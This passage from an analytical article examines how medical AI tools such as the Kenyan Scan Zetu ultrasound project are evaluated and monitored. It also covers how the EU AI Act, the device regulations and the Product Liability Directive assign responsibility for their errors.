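Most of this makes sense, since a prototype that no patient depends on has little need for a yearly audit. It is odd, however, that the guideline highly recommends that developers of deployable tools evaluate bias, but only recommends that they collect the information they would need to do it, such as patients' age, sex and ethnicity. A developer who chose not to collect this information would then be unable to evaluate bias. The reason given for caution is privacy, because such details make patients easier to identify.

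Lekadir and colleagues accept in the BMJ paper that following the guideline may bring substantial costs, which could fall hardest on small developers and poorer health systems. They also argue that adopting it early could save money, because fixing a finished tool often means rebuilding much of it. They have no figures for either claim, and no data on how many hospitals monitor their tools in this way. The savings would go mainly to developers, while hospitals would bear much of the cost of local tests and audits. That is a serious obstacle in health systems like the NHS, where many providers lack the expertise even to assess and buy AI.

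### The AI passport

Monitoring produces a lot of information, and the 2022 Parliament study proposes a standard place to keep it. The four authors suggest that regulators introduce an "AI passport", a record in the same format for every medical AI tool in every country. It would cover at least five kinds of information:

- the model: who owns and developed it, its intended use, and how it works
- the data: where the training and test data came from, and whether they are real or simulated
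- evaluation: accuracy, robustness, biases and known limits
- use: failures in practice, and how often clinicians disagree with the tool
- maintenance: software versions, recent updates and the date of the last evaluation

With such a record, the Barcelona hospital could have seen before buying the model that its developers had trained it on images from one manufacturer's scanner. After an error, investigators could find out which version was running and when it was last tested.

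The entries on use and maintenance would be the most valuable and the hardest to keep current, because much of the information would have to come from hospitals. The proposal doesn't explain who would collect it. A passport would also be only as reliable as the tests recorded in it, so the question of who performs them applies here too. FUTURE-AI gives the idea a much smaller role, mentioning an AI passport only as one example of technical documentation.

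### Scan Zetu

These standards can be applied to Lekadir's own ultrasound project in Kenya. Scan Zetu, Swahili for "our ultrasound", lets nurses and midwives with little ultrasound training scan pregnant women using cheap portable devices. AI helps interpret the images and detect possible complications. By late November 2026, according to Sáez, three clinics had used it to examine more than 1,000 women and found complications in more than 300, all of them treatable.

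These numbers show that clinics can use the tool and that women will come to be scanned, but they don't measure its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, if 250 of 1,000 women had a complication, a good tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 300 women, 225 correctly and 75 wrongly, and miss 25 complications. A poor tool with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also flag 300 women, but 150 of them wrongly, and it would miss 100 complications. False alarms are less of a worry if specialists confirmed all 300 cases in Kenya, but Sáez's article doesn't mention who confirmed them. Even if they did, the number of complications missed among the other 700 or so women would still be unknown.

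The counts also don't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having a scan at all. *Routine antenatal ultrasound by nurse-midwives in rural Kenya*, a trial of a similar service apparently without AI, found that nurse-midwives could provide basic scans after fairly short training, with close supervision and virtual support. Such a service might have found some of the complications that Scan Zetu found.

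No published evaluation of Scan Zetu appears to exist under that name. The closest official account is probably CORDIS's *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Accessible Medical Imaging Across Resource-Limited Settings*, a progress report on Lekadir's AIMIX project in the EU's research database. It describes the same kind of work in Kenya but doesn't use the name Scan Zetu. Between January 2023 and June 2025, the team recruited over 1,349 pregnant women and collected more than 1,900 "blind sweeps" as a dataset for training AI. In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe across the abdomen along a set path, without having to find or interpret a particular view. If the two accounts include some of the same women, some of the 1,000 may have supplied training data, and results from them would not be an external test.

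The lab has tested parts of the technology. In *Tanya Akumu Academic CV*, one of Lekadir's doctoral students reports third place among 144 participants in a 2024 competition to measure the fetal abdomen from blind sweeps. In *Adaptive Frame Selection for Gestational Age Estimation from Blind Sweep Fetal Ultrasound*, Akumu, Elbatel and colleagues worked on estimating how far a pregnancy has advanced. Akumu's CV also lists a broader paper with Lekadir on AI that interprets obstetric sweeps, which was under review in 2025. In Larson's scheme, this work falls mostly in the feasibility and capability phases, while the clinics in Kenya have already moved on to real patients.

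Other teams have designed studies that can measure accuracy in African clinics. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a test of an existing model on 192 people in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* is a protocol for testing a commercial system in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The system's developers trained the algorithm on more than 2 million images from Australia, India and the UK, so the African sites will provide an external test. Both studies concern estimating gestational age, which is an easier task than finding the range of complications Scan Zetu is meant to detect.

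An experienced sonographer could measure what Scan Zetu misses by rescanning a random sample of the women it cleared. The team could measure what the AI adds by comparing midwives who use it with equally trained midwives who don't. Lekadir's next project, GenAIMIX, could do both. The University of Barcelona announced a 150,000-euro grant for it in *A UB project will develop generative AI assistants for resource-limited hospitals*. The project will build AI assistants that work offline and guide staff through a scan. The team plans to evaluate them in three rural maternity clinics in Kenya, looking at how well midwives and nurses take scans and how they use them. The university hasn't said whether there will be a comparison group.

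## EU regulation and responsibility for errors

Lekadir's detailed comments on EU law are in the 2022 Parliament study, where he and his three co-authors examined the device regulations then in force and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Some of the study's objections still apply to the final law, but one was partly wrong even about the draft.

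### How a tool reaches the market

Two regulations from 2017 cover medical AI in the EU. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) applies to software such as the hypothetical Barcelona mammogram model. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) applies to tests on samples taken from the body, so it would cover a program that looks for cancer cells in a biopsy.

No central EU agency approves these tools. The manufacturer states what its product is for, which determines the risk class. It then gathers clinical evidence, writes technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, checking and correcting the product. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body must inspect this material. If the product passes, the manufacturer adds the CE mark and can sell it throughout the EU, but must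 keep collecting safety data.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. Developers must train and test it on relevant, representative data, build in logging and human oversight, explain its limits to users, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the device assessment, so a medical tool doesn't need a separate approval. The requirements don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

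### Tools that continue to learn

Lekadir and colleagues objected that neither the 2017 regulations nor the draft AI Act took account of AI that keeps learning after its release. Retraining a model might count as a "substantial modification" and force the manufacturer to have it assessed again. A manufacturer that found its model getting worse might therefore put off fixing it, which would be a serious problem for the monitoring that Lekadir and colleagues recommend.

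However, Article 43(4) of the draft already dealt with part of this problem. It allowed a manufacturer to describe future changes to a learning system and have them assessed along with the original product. Changes that matched this description would not count as substantial modifications. The final Act includes the same provision, and the 2026 amendments did not change it.

The Barcelona developers might, for instance, plan to retrain their model every six months on new mammograms and release each version only if it still found 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If the notified body accepted this plan, they could release those versions without another assessment under the AI Act. They would need a new assessment if they made an unplanned change that affected the model's compliance or began selling it for a different purpose.

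This helps most with changes that developers can foresee. The makers of the retinal model could have planned to retrain its first network for new scanners, but no plan can cover every kind of dataset shift. The provision also has no effect on the MDR, under which a notified body may still have to approve the same update. So the study was wrong that the draft had no mechanism for continuous learning, but its concern that updates could be slow and expensive was reasonable.

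### Bias

The study's criticism of device law on bias was fairer. The MDR requires clinical evidence for the patients a product is meant for, which may expose some bias, but it has no specific rule on examining training data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to look for biases in their data that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them.

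Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system reinforces bias as it learns. For example, if the mammogram model wrongly clears a woman, she is less likely to have a biopsy, so her scan may enter the next training set labelled as healthy.

To check for some biases, a developer or hospital needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk AI use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. In 2026 the EU extended this permission to hospitals that use high-risk AI and to developers of other AI. They may use the data only if there is no adequate alternative, and must delete them afterwards. This weakens one reason for FUTURE-AI's caution about collecting patients' personal details. But the new rule doesn't require hospitals to look for bias, and it forbids giving other parties access to the data, which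 may make outside audits harder.

### Which tools are high risk

Lekadir and colleagues also argued that not all medical AI is high risk. For example, they considered the risk minimal for software that outlines organs or tumours on a scan, because a clinician can see and correct a bad outline. They suggested that the law might need a way to separate low-risk from high-risk tools within healthcare.

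The final Act separates them only crudely. Under Article 6, a medical AI tool is high risk if it meets two conditions:

- it is a medical device itself, or a safety component of one
- device law requires a notified body to assess that device

The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and every device in those classes needs assessment by a notified body. Most other medical software is in class I and doesn't need this assessment. A program that only books appointments isn't a medical device. A separate list in the AI Act makes a few other health uses high risk, including triage of emergency patients. The 2023 FUTURE-AI preprint was therefore too sweeping when it described the Act as classing all healthcare AI as high risk.

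Outlining software will usually be high risk, because doctors use the outlines to diagnose disease or plan treatment. The Act exempts AI that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exemption applies to the Act's separate list of uses, not to medical devices. In 2026 the European Union added that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component. That could help a company whose scanner includes a minor AI feature, but it does little for one that sells outlining software on its own, because the software is then the device.

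The study's objection therefore still holds, although its example is less harmless than it sounds. Radiotherapy staff use tumour outlines to aim radiation, and a busy clinician might accept a bad one. An outline that a cardiologist uses to measure a heart is probably less dangerous. A good exemption would depend on what clinicians do with the outline. Lekadir has an interest in this question, since his group ran the M&Ms challenge for heart-outlining software and lighter rules would benefit developers of such tools.

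### One law for every industry

The broadest complaint in the study was that the draft covered every part of society but ignored the particular risks of healthcare. Lekadir and colleagues wanted risk assessment to be part of certification and to differ between fields such as surgery, genomics and mental health. They cited a 2021 plan in which the US Food and Drug Administration called for rules tailored to medical AI.

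The AI Act is still a general law. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union defends this by arguing that the Act complements product law. The MDR deals with the safety of medical devices, while the AI Act covers problems common to many AI systems, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and cyberattacks. This reasonably answers the charge that the law ignores medical risks, but the Act still lacks the field-by-field rules the study's authors wanted. Developers of suicide-risk models and mammogram models, for example, face the same general requirement to use representative data.

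Manufacturers object to having to follow two laws at once. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, complains that medical devices stayed under the high-risk rules while industrial AI won an exemption. It wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the MDR and IVDR alone. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* that a panel of regulatory experts at a conference in Barcelona also called for a simpler framework for healthcare AI.

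The overlap also helps firms that already comply with the MDR, since many of the Act's demands will be familiar. Both laws require risk management, technical documentation, quality procedures and monitoring after sale, and a manufacturer can combine much of this work. But the Act's rules on training data and logging go further than the MDR, and a small company may struggle to work out what they require in practice. The extra work will probably be easier for a large manufacturer than for a university lab making its first device.

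The European Union has promised to reduce the overlap. By August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on following both laws. It must also specify which AI Act requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. Until then, manufacturers won't know how much duplication will remain.

### A proposal to move medical devices

A separate reform could change much more. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, but apply to products under Section B laws only if the EU writes the requirements into the relevant product law.

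The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of Section A, but the European Union ordered the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

The Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a final law. For now, the AI Act's high-risk rules are due to apply directly to medical devices in 2028.

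The main opposition comes from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association warned against using the device reform to take medical products out of the AI Act. On the day of the vote, it warned that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both TÜV-Verband and MedTech Europe have a financial interest in the outcome, since TÜV-Verband's members earn money from inspections and MedTech Europe's members would save money if there were fewer.

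The reform could also shrink the high-risk category indirectly. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the reform would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. If some AI software moved into a class that needs no notified body, it would no longer be high risk under Article 6, even if devices stayed in Section A.

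Lekadir's 2022 argument doesn't clearly favour either side. His team's call for rules specific to healthcare resembles the industry's request for a single pathway through device law, but the team wanted to extend the requirements and strengthen validation. Moving devices to Section B would fit those aims only if the EU added equally strong AI rules to the MDR and IVDR.

### The delay to 2028

The high-risk rules for medical devices were originally due in August 2027, but a law has now delayed them. The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

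The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A manufacturer that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still working on the others.

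| Date | What happens under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device inspectors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

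Making the template optional is a small setback for Lekadir's monitoring proposals. The original Act required the Commission to set a standard format for monitoring plans, but the European Union dropped this requirement to give companies more flexibility. Monitoring remains compulsory, but hospitals may find it harder to compare plans from different manufacturers.

Manufacturers can also keep selling a model that goes on sale before August 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design. This is a strange incentive for AI, because a company that improves an ageing tool may then have to meet all the new requirements. The amendments don't specify when retraining counts as a design change. The 2030 deadline limits the problem for systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools for many public hospitals.

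Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI. The delay is easier to defend if the standards are ready by 2028, since without it companies would have had to guess what inspectors would accept. In the meantime, the MDR and IVDR still protect patients, but the new rules on training data and logging do not yet apply.

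### Who answers for an error

In his February 2022 interview, Lekadir named confusion over responsibility as one of the main risks of medical AI. He and his three co-authors make the argument more fully in the Parliament study. If the Barcelona model missed a tumour, for example, the developers might have trained it on poor data, the hospital might have changed its scanner without checking the model, or the radiologist might have ignored a warning. Lekadir and his colleagues say it can be very hard to tell which of these caused the harm, especially if nobody can explain the model's output.

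The authors fear that clinicians will then get the blame. A doctor who can't account for a decision may lose her licence, whereas software developers mostly work under ethical codes with weaker penalties. The authors argue that clinicians won't adopt AI if they expect to answer for every error, and that patients will lose trust if nobody answers for them. Both predictions are plausible, but the authors offer no data for either. They want the law to define each party's role and hold manufacturers accountable, and they want dedicated medical AI regulators to enforce it.

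The AI Act assigns many of the responsibilities for medical AI to manufacturers and hospitals. Manufacturers are responsible for design, documentation and monitoring. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep logs and report serious incidents. For medical devices, these duties will start in August 2028. The Act creates no agency for medical AI and leaves enforcement mainly to the national authorities that already supervise devices. A dedicated agency might have more expertise, but a hospital with a faulty AI-equipped scanner could then have to deal with two regulators.

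Responsibility is less clear for general chatbots, which many doctors already use. Software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a chatbot sold for general use normally isn't one. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives such a system a new, high-risk purpose can become its legal provider and take on the developer's duties. The original company must then share documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that built a diagnostic tool on such a chatbot could therefore be responsible for a model it couldn't inspect. It is uncertain how Article 25 would apply to a doctor who only asks a chatbot for advice.

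### What EU liability law provides

Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't compensate injured patients. Lekadir and colleagues expected the European Commission to propose new liability rules in 2022, and that September it proposed two directives. The EU adopted one, a new Product Liability Directive, in 2024, but the Commission abandoned the other, on liability for AI, in 2025.

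Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products sold after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The patient has to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

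- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so patients can't use a breach of them to establish a defect before then. They can still rely on breaches of the MDR or IVDR.

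The directive also fits Lekadir's emphasis on monitoring. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it can be if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modifies a model without the manufacturer's involvement can become liable as its manufacturer. Hospitals that want to retrain a tool on local patients would be safer leaving that work to the developer.

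These rules make manufacturers much more answerable, but they don't provide the unified system of responsibility that the Parliament study called for. National law still decides whether a doctor or hospital was negligent, and the answer can differ between countries. Some patients may also have no claim against anyone. If the Barcelona model finds 90% of tumours, as its manufacturer promised, one missed tumour doesn't prove that the model was defective. If the radiologist also took reasonable care, the patient could have a late diagnosis and no right to compensation under either set of rules.
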